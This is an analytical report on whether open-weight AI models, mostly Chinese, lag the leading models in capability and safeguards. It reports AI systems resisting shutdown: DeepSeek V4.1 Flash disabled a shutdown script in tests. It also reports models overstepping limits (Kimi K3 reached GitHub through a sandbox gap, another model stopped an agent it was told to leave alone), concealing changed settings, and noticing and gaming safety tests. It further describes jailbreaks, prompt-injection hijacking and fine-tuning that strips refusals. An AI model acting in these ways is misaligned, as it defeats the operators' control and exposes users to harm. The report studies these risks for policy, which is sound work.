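In one test, the model had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, starting with access to the network. The full attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven of ten. With only ten attempts, Kimi K3's single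 success is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

The other test gave the models 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and asked them to build exploits, programs that turn a flaw into a working attack. The test gives credit for each stage of an attack. The last and most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any program on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the leading American models reached it in an average of 20 tasks. With partial progress counted, Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

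Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the network. The testers had turned off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. An attacker who can't get past those safeguards might therefore find Kimi K3 more useful, even though it is the weaker model.

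The institutes called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber capability rests on the exploit test alone. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a path through it. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself after someone had chosen the target and given it initial access.

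*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security research company Irregular, supports that reading. Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3, which became the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, had completed one. On Irregular's hardest test, which requires finding new flaws in real software, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no confirmed result.

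Kimi K3 had failed to build complete exploits, but about a month later GLM-5.3 succeeded. Z.ai published its weights in late August, and Anthropic tested it on the same 41 flaws, with ten attempts at each. According to Kumari, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell in April, managed 56, a difference that chance could easily explain. Anthropic used its own set-up, so these rates can't be compared with the institutes' figures. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models of its own day. Irregular found that it completed three of 13 attack scenarios, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

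### How followers catch up

Cheaper chips and better algorithms help both followers and leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. An access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect lets all developers, including the leaders, get more from the same budget. If costs halve, a follower with $50 million can build what used to take $100 million, but a leader with $1 billion can build what would have taken $2 billion. Old capabilities therefore spread while the biggest spenders keep reaching new ones first.

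Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' models. In distillation, a developer sends many prompts to another model, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies do this openly with their own models to make small, cheap versions, but doing it to a competitor's model against the competitor's terms of use is disputed.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of extracting Claude's capabilities in this way, through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, two US House committees opened an investigation into Chinese models. The House Committee on Homeland Security's announcement, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), lists unauthorised distillation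 among the concerns behind it. That summer, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind its claim. Even if the claim is right, it is unclear how much distillation helped them catch up. If exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its 2024 model V3 on about 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But a small amount of well-chosen material can matter a great deal late in training, when a model learns how to work through a problem. Interconnects explains the Chinese companies' pace mainly by other factors, such as how quickly they release what they have.

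Followers can also develop capabilities themselves, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company specifically trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

### Whether safety comes along with capability

A distilled model learns to imitate the teacher model's answers in its training data. If these include refusals of dangerous requests, it will learn to refuse some of those requests. But a developer seeking capability has little reason to collect refusals. It prompts the teacher on the programming and mathematics it wants its own model to learn, and can delete any refusals as failed answers. The new model then learns the teacher's skill at ordinary tasks but little about which tasks to refuse, unless the developer adds that training itself.

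In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to prefer owls too, which suggests that traits may pass between models unnoticed. But the effect disappeared when the two had different base models, as is usual when one company distils another's model. Followers are therefore unlikely to pick up a leader's caution by accident.

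A developer can't acquire system-level safeguards by distilling a model such as Claude. A classifier that screens requests is a separate program, and the model's answers contain no copy of it. Monitoring and account bans depend on the records and staff of whoever runs the service.

A follower's model trained on another model's answers may still lack skills that the other model's developer blocks. The Decoder offers this as a possible reason why Kimi K3 did much worse on exploits than its general scores would suggest. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests for cyberattacks, so a set of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation fits the results, but Moonshot may simply have focused its training elsewhere. Such a gap lasts only until a developer trains the missing skill directly, as Z.ai did.

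### How many people use these models

The harm a follower's missing safeguards can do also depends on who uses its models. In November 2026, the House committees published a report on American companies' dependence on Chinese open-weight models. Its main figure, as reported by Uren (2026), comes from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. In August, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, accounted for 60% of the tokens that American customers requested through the service.

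This share covers only OpenRouter's customers, who probably care more about price than most. It leaves out anyone who uses ChatGPT or buys directly from Anthropic. Closed providers were far ahead in spending, though, taking 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The committees warned that figures like OpenRouter's could greatly understate total use of open-weight models, because companies can run these models on their own machines, where no outside service counts the use.

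The report examined Airbnb, the delivery service DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. All three said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. Anysphere built its own programming model on top of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted and surrounds them with overlapping protections. Businesses can thus add system-level safeguards that the developer left out, but criminals won't.

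Few people can run the strongest open-weight models at home. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and one widely used program for running models requires at least eight of Nvidia's most powerful processors. The best open-weight model that fits on a single processor scored 23 points below the top of the index that Mozilla used, which is a lag of much more than four months. The hardware requirements exclude some amateurs, but anybody can rent time on a larger machine. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though the model did not complete the attack. An attempt of the same length with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85.

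### Using the lead time

Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude from their two effects that everybody can learn from the leaders' experience what is coming, even if followers ignore the leaders' fixes. The largest investors tend to reach dangerous capabilities first, so they can test for these capabilities and share what they find while few others have them. Governments can then develop defences or slow the spread of the most dangerous capabilities.

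In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former OpenAI board member, gave the name "adaptation buffer" to the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argues that trying to keep a capability out of most people's hands is unlikely to work for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls so fast. A good policy would use the buffer to make the capability less dangerous once it spreads.

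Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, go further and would put most defences outside the models. A model asked to write a persuasive email often lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud. Email filters and banks can catch the fraud whichever model wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor call this approach resilience and prefer it to controls on who may build AI, which they think would concentrate power and leave society fragile if the controls failed. In their view, a careless developer does less damage when the protection doesn't depend on developers.

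All three arguments depend on defenders finishing before the follower catches up, whether or not the follower learns anything. A six-month lag is plenty of time to change a spam filter but very little time to replace a hospital's computers.

### What happened after Mythos Preview

The clearest trial so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The model could build sophisticated attacks on software without human help, so Anthropic offered it to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. It describes the programme as a head start and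 says that comparable models "have now arrived".

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, giving selected security partners early access. Defenders therefore had a head start of about 143 days over anyone who could download a similar model, including the two weeks from Z.ai's delay.

After someone finds a software flaw, somebody has to confirm and report it, the software's maintainers have to write and test a patch, and every user has to install it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally gives a maintainer 90 days before it makes a flaw public. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2024) found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be using, and that about 8% were still open after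 a year.

These figures give a rough test of the lead time. Suppose a defender used Mythos Preview to find a flaw on the first day and the maintainer took the full 90 days to release a patch. Half of the affected systems would still be unpatched 55 days later, on day 145, two days after GLM-5.3's weights came out. For a flaw found in July, the patch might not have been ready by then. If the lag had been eight months, or about 243 days, users would have had about 150 days to install the first patch, and far fewer systems would have been exposed.

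The real figures could be better or worse. Maintainers can fix an urgent flaw in days, and browsers update themselves. But the 10,000 is a count of flaws found. People, many of them volunteers, have to check and repair them, and using a model to find thousands of flaws doesn't increase the number of people available to do that.

Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to learn what was wrong and then target anyone who hasn't installed it. In April, Chmura expected this kind of attack to increase. It has also become cheap. Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests of a smaller version of GLM-5.3, a researcher gave the model public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and another known one, and the model combined them into a working attack. This took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of the researcher's, and $20.40. Finding and patching a flaw can therefore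 leave users worse off than before if they don't install the fix.

The head start still helped wherever defenders finished patching before late August. The leaders' models also improve while followers catch up with the old ones, so defenders with access to the best closed models can keep searching for flaws a few months ahead of everyone else. Defenders can use open-weight models too, and Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws they had found with GLM-5.3 to the maintainer. But defenders fall behind when new flaws turn up faster than people can patch them, even if followers stay just as far behind the leaders.

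### Where time helps less

Software is the favourable case, because one team can write a fix and send it to millions of machines overnight. Nothing similar exists for a new disease. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and even with almost unlimited money, regulators did not authorise the first fully tested vaccine until that December. Those 11 months exceed every lag in the table, and most people waited longer for a dose. Some preparation can come earlier, such as stocking protective equipment or having the companies that make DNA to order carry out checks, but governments would have to act on a warning before any outbreak confirmed it. It is also unclear how much time they would have. AISI states that its cyber results support no conclusion about other capabilities, and the general estimates are weak evidence of laboratory skill.

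Institutions are slow to act even when warned. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force 40 months later, in August 2024. Followers with a lag of four to eight months could catch up five to ten times in that period. Hospitals and water companies often keep equipment for decades, and the supplier may no longer exist to patch it. For them, a few months' lead is useful mainly for temporary measures, such as disconnecting a vulnerable machine from the internet.

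With misaligned systems, the leading developers are the first danger. If the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first, they will also be the first to build a model capable of escaping their control, and no earlier developer's experience will have given them time to prepare. Events in 2026 fit this. The Straits Times reports that Reuters had identified at least 20 studies and evaluations in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, hid failures or tried to get round restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any had escaped its operator's control, whereas American companies' agents had.

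After a leader survives such a failure, the time before others catch up can be used to secure networks, which helps them resist both criminals and misaligned models. This limits the damage a system can do from outside, but it offers much less protection if a follower's model deceives the people who run it or pursues its own aims in work they have trusted it with. The follower's own engineers are best placed to catch that, using whatever tests and safeguards they have chosen to adopt.

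## What tests show about followers' safeguards

Outsiders can partly check which safeguards a follower has adopted, since anyone with access to a model can send it dangerous requests and count how many it answers. Government testers have published such results since 2025, mostly for Chinese models. They found that followers' models resist misuse much less than leaders' models do, though the gap varies by developer and kind of request. There is less evidence on misaligned behaviour, and it does not clearly show that leaders' models do better.

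### DeepSeek's weak refusals

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. One part combined overtly malicious requests with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt so that a model does what it would normally refuse. The most secure DeepSeek model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

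Even an 8% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success 57% of the time, close to the *International AI Safety Report*'s estimate of about half. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model may refuse some requests no matter how often someone repeats them. A string of refused requests also gives a closed developer the chance to notice the attacker and close the account, whereas at a 94% success rate the attacker seldom needs a second attempt.

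CAISI also tested how easily attackers could hijack agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as email. An attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords. The victim is usually the developer's own customer, so even a company that cares little about public safety has a commercial reason to prevent hijacking.

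CAISI next evaluated a Chinese model in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. It reported on the model's capabilities, political censorship and adoption, but not on whether the model refused dangerous requests. The censorship results show that restrictions can be selective. In Chinese, the model's answers matched about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with 7% in English.

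In May 2026, *Security Stress Test*, a report by Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine for the safety research group FAR.AI, found that a publicly known bypass of an earlier DeepSeek model still worked on its successor, V4 Pro. People had already shared the bypass on social media, so DeepSeek could easily have learned of it. The researchers also ran their test on DeepSeek's own service, where the company could have applied a fix at any time. A lasting defence against every variant of a bypass is difficult, and leading developers don't have one either, but a filter for one widely shared text is easy to build. DeepSeek probably lacked the will to act on this lesson.

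### What GLM-5.2 refused and what it did not

The fullest government test of a follower's safeguards is CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, completed in July 2026. CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. It sent them first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on the model being tested. Other AI models graded the answers. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both with and without the jailbreak. The jailbreak often made its answers less detailed, so an attacker who got past a refusal might have gained little.

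GLM-5.2's safeguards never stepped in when CAISI gave it ten tasks from the test of browser flaws that the institutes later used on Kimi K3. The model had up to 300 turns to build an exploit. With so few tasks, the true refusal rate could still be as high as about 31%, and all ten concerned the same part of the same browser. Still, the result contrasts sharply with the 30 requests. CAISI's explanation is that the safeguards don't fully prevent help with attacks when nothing in the task is openly malicious, which would mean they mainly stop people who announce their intentions.

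It isn't clear that a model should refuse such tasks, because defenders also build exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious. Hugging Face's investigators lost time when American models refused to help them. A developer that runs its own service can block this work by default and allow it for customers it has checked. Z.ai could do the same for its own customers, but it has no way to check people who download the weights.

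CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models, but many more than the American models, and in more detail. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how fully, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless answer would have counted against GLM-5.2 as much as a dangerous one.

GLM-5.2 did best against hijacking. CAISI tried 31 public attacks on it, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system that keeps inventing new attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the American closed ones. Z.ai may have worked harder on protection its customers want than on protection that mostly benefits strangers, as the economics of shared dangers would predict,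 but one model's results are weak evidence for that.

### When nobody asked for harm

Tests for misalignment examine what a model does when its user has no harmful aim. They are harder to compare, because the results depend heavily on the scenarios testers invent. Petri, a tool that Anthropic made public in October 2025, is one attempt at a common scale. It uses one AI model to run the tested model through simulated conversations and tasks, and another to score the transcripts for behaviour such as deception. In Anthropic's first trial, which covered 14 models, its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. Anthropic singled out Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 for deceiving users. Only one of those three came from a Chinese developer, and Google is one of the leading developers. The trial is now old, and Anthropic made both the tool and one of the two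 top-scoring models.

Fangcun AI, a safety organisation in Beijing, produced the most detailed recent evidence about a follower. In October 2026, it ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through DeepSeek's public service. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, DeepSeek gave the group no money, free computing or special access.

One of the evaluations tested whether the model would let itself be switched off. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, the model worked through a series of mathematics problems on a simulated computer, then received a warning that starting the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. It could allow the shutdown or alter the script, and it disabled the script in 39% of trials. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow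 the shutdown, the rate fell to 2.56%.

The difference suggests the model was mostly trying to finish its task and had not understood that its operators wanted it to stop. The researchers cautioned that the result does not show a conscious wish to avoid being switched off. But clear instructions didn't always help. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, even though it had been told not to interfere with it. In other trials, it changed settings to get around a restriction and then changed them back, so anyone who checked only at the end might have found nothing wrong.

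Fangcun published figures only for DeepSeek's models, but American models have behaved similarly. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, ran much the same shutdown test and found that some of OpenAI's models disabled the shutdown script, again more often when they were not explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The two tests were set up differently, so their results are not a reliable way to rank DeepSeek against OpenAI.

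### Kimi K3 and the open door

In August 2026, news outlets reported that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment. Frontier Security, an American company, ran the test and had built the environment with Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AISI. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) wrongly called it a British government environment. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the network settings allowed some outgoing traffic, including connections to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Kimi K3 found this opening and used it to pursue its goal.

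Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, acknowledged the leak but argued that the model's use of it showed a lack of internal guardrails. He has a point, since a well-behaved model should respect the purpose of a boundary even if the boundary has a gap. But the incident is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than the leaders' models, which have left test environments too. Moon (2026), in *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*, observes that Kimi K3 attacked no third party. The experimental OpenAI model, by contrast, infiltrated Hugging Face. However, the version of Kimi K3 tested was the one available to the public, whereas some of the American incidents involved unreleased models or models with their safeguards lowered.

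The leaders' longer record of incidents may partly reflect greater openness. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, searched Chinese developers' technical papers for similar incidents. The papers describe agents that exploited network access their test environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal systems. None describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming anyone outside the company. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The United States had no comprehensive federal disclosure requirement either, but OpenAI and Anthropic published their incidents.

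Another weakness of all these behavioural tests is that models increasingly recognise them. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never noticing they were being tested to noticing nearly as often as American ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional. Fangcun gave the same warning about V4.1 Flash. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, and a newer model may seem safer than an older one merely because it is better at recognising tests.

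### Grading whole companies

A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests well and still do nothing to look for new dangers, so the *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' wider practices. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the index in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. It sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

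| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Information sharing | Overall, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B− | B+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | B− | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | B− | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D− | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | C− | D | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | C− | D | D− |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D− | D− | D |
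| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D− | Not graded |

An A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0. The index lists OpenAI's grade as C+ in one place, but OpenAI's score is just below the 2.3 required for a C+. The index does not include Moonshot, which makes some of the strongest open-weight models.

The three failing companies are xAI (American), DeepSeek (Chinese) and Mistral (French). xAI has a published safety framework, but the reviewers found no procedure connecting it to decisions about releasing models. They also criticised the company over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors on a large scale. DeepSeek and Mistral had no framework and did badly on the safety benchmarks. According to the reviewers, Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

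The current harms column is the most relevant to how followers' models behave, because it relies mainly on benchmark results and recorded incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− in this column, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. Their overall grades are so much lower mainly because of areas in which companies have to provide evidence of their safety work. Both got an F for risk assessment, where the reviewers found little or nothing to assess.

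The institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that doesn't publish its practices. Chinese developers publish very little. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* describes a review by SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, only nine of which had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run tests without publishing the results, and the review included no comparable figure for American developers.

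Differences in disclosure can't explain the whole ranking. Averaging the grades without the information-sharing category leaves the same three companies in the lead, in the same order, and the same three at the bottom. But the grades for safety frameworks and risk assessment also depend on what companies publish, so this check removes only part of disclosure's effect. The ranking also reflects the institute's own preferences, since one indicator rewards companies for endorsing a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, against building superintelligence for now.

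Testing in private is also a fault, even if the follower's model is safe, because other developers learn nothing from the work and neither customers nor governments can check it.

### Why the gap is hard to explain

Most of the test results compare rich American companies that keep their weights closed with less wealthy Chinese companies that publish theirs. The results therefore don't show whether a difference between the groups comes from nationality, openness, resources or caution.

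CAISI's test set-up adds to the difficulty. For GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models, CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers without adding filters. When it tested the American models' safeguards, it kept the developers' classifiers on, as they are for ordinary customers. The earlier DeepSeek tests also used locally run weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

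This comparison is the right one for someone worried about criminals, who can download a Chinese model and run it without filters but must use an American closed model with its filters. It is a poor way to compare what the companies have taught their models, because an American filter may have stopped some requests that the model itself would have answered. CAISI also did not test the protection on Z.ai's own service, which might have given different results.

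Struppek and colleagues got past V4 Pro's safeguards on DeepSeek's own service, despite any filters the company was running there. The lack of filters in CAISI's set-up therefore can't be the only reason for DeepSeek's poor results.

CAISI also belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a threat. When it published the 2025 results, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous". The November report by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and its partner committee opens by comparing Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid to remove from American networks. The White House has instructed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. CAISI therefore has more reason to look for faults in Chinese models than in those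 of a careless American company. Some of its test questions are also private, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

The results show less bias than those instructions might suggest. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack and refused most openly malicious requests. British testers endorsed the finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and a group in Beijing found serious faults in a DeepSeek model. A political motive may have influenced which models CAISI tested and how officials described the results, but it is unlikely to have produced a difference as large as 94% versus 8%.

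Separating the other causes would require testing companies that don't fit the usual pattern. xAI is American and well funded, and it sells its newest models as a service, yet it fails the index. This suggests that a developer's attitude matters a good deal even when it has money and controls its weights. Z.ai, by contrast, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 and publishes its weights, yet its model refused most of CAISI's malicious requests. OpenAI's gpt-oss would also be useful to test because it is an open-weight model from a leading American developer. CAISI included it in the 2025 evaluation, but the agency's announcement gives no separate safeguard figure for it.

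Even with these caveats, the evidence against DeepSeek is strong, at least up to May 2026, because its models failed under different testers and on its own service. GLM-5.2 answered biology questions more readily than the American products, and the difference looks real, though filters may account for some of it. Z.ai and Moonshot had both released models whose safeguards did not block exploit development, whatever safeguards the companies offered on their own services. The tests don't show whether followers' models are more misaligned than leaders' models. Both deceive people and get round restrictions in tests, but no recent test has measured them on the same scale.

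### Whether followers are improving

The clearest sign of progress comes from Fangcun, which compared DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with earlier V4 models. The new model did better in tests involving blackmail, dangerous tools and explicit permission to shut it down. The Straits Times does not report whether the new model also resists jailbreaks better, and some of the improvement could come from the model recognising that it was being tested.

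Z.ai also seems to be ahead of other Chinese developers. GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models on the same test, and resisted hijacking for longer. These results compare companies at one time, so they don't measure how quickly any of them is improving. CAISI's 2025 and 2026 results can't be used to measure improvement either, because the 2025 tests used one common jailbreak and the 2026 tests used the best of 30 for each model.

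In the index, by contrast, Z.ai fell from D to D− between winter 2025 and summer 2026, and DeepSeek and xAI fell from D to F. Only Meta rose. But the institute had added two indicators and a new reviewer in the meantime, and it stopped collecting evidence 13 days before GLM-5.2 came out. The index also measures what companies plan and publish, which can stay poor even as their models get better at refusing harmful requests.

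Better refusals reduce the danger only if they improve faster than the model's abilities, because a refusal rate that is tolerable in one model may be too low in a more capable one. In 2025, R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests, but it could solve only about 36% of the tasks in each of two sets of cyber tests, so much of its help would have been of limited use. GLM-5.2 refuses far more, but about ten weeks after its release Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could build complete browser exploits.

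## Which fixes survive when weights are published

Z.ai could train GLM-5.3 to refuse any requests it chose, but once it published the weights, anyone with a copy could change what the model refused. Most of the fixes leading developers rely on require control of the servers, the user accounts or the only copy of the model. A developer that publishes its weights keeps that control only over the copies it runs itself.

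| Fix | What it does | What publication does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests | The refusals come with the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can remove them |
| Classifiers | Screen requests and answers for dangerous content | The developer can publish them too, but whoever runs the model can leave them off |
| Monitoring | Shows the developer how people use the model, so that it can spot abuse | Continues only on the developer's own service |
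| Account bans | Cut off people who misuse the model | Lose their force, because a banned user can download a copy |
| Limited access | Reserves the strongest capabilities for customers the developer has checked | Ends |
| Later patches | Correct faults that come to light after release | Reach only the people who choose to install them |
| Withdrawal | Takes a dangerous model out of use | Closes the developer's own service, while existing copies keep working |

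Of these, only refusal training is part of the weights, and anyone who has the weights can remove it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) says that hundreds of such versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. Licence terms are a weak substitute for control. The Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited it.

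### Why a new version does not replace the old one

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have recalled the copies people already had.

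In a hypothetical case, two developers each release a model on 1 March. Two months later, a researcher finds that both give detailed help with a type of fraud.

| Date | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer opens its service | The developer publishes the weights |
| 1 May | The researcher reports the flaw, and the developer blocks such requests the same day | The developer blocks such requests on its own service, but not on anyone else's copy |
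| 15 May | A retrained version replaces the old one for every customer | The developer publishes a retrained version for anyone who wants it |
| 1 June | No customer can reach the faulty version | The faulty version still runs on an unknown number of machines |

Both models were open to abuse for 61 days before anyone reported the flaw. The closed developer can search its records for people who exploited it during that time, but the open-weight developer has records only for its own service. At gpt-oss's download rate, the faulty model would have reached about 6 million downloads by 1 May, though many would be repeats or automated.

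After 15 May, the new version's effect depends on who wants it. People who run unpatched software are usually the ones at risk, so they have a reason to update. A fraudster running the March model benefits from its fault and will keep it. Later versions can therefore correct faults that hurt a model's own users, such as vulnerability to hijacking, but they do little about misuse.

The open-weight developer can still build what it learns into its next model. But if the new safeguard is easy to remove, a fraudster can strip it out and use the newer, more capable model. Publishing weights therefore brings back part of the problem of having only one try, because a model's own protection against misuse has to be in place on the day of release.

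### Training refusals to last

Refusals are easy to remove because developers usually add them only after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that this later training often works as a "wrapper" that suppresses a behaviour but leaves the underlying capability in place.

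Researchers have tried to make a model's refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the developer simulates attempts to modify the model during training and adjusts the weights so that the refusals survive. Another approach, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing whenever dangerous material comes up, so that it can't give a coherent answer.

These defences have done badly when other people test them. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of modification to 21 open-weight models, including five versions of a Meta model to which other researchers had added defences. They tried 40 settings for each pairing of model and modification, and discarded any result in which the model lost more than 10% of its score on a test of general ability. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how fully and convincingly the model complied with harmful requests.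 In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74, with or without added defences.

The score does not show whether the answers would have worked. Most of the models were small, with no more than 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), although Hossain and colleagues also tested two larger sizes. The 10% limit makes the result more worrying because, without it, some modified models looked dangerous on the compliance score but had lost much of the ability that would make their help useful.

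Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and independent results. Researchers who create defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best have lasted only several hundred steps. The creators tend to train against a narrow range of modifications, so a different one may get through. Defences that last longer often damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

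### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Removing a model's refusals won't reveal dangerous knowledge it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch on different selections of the same data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens.

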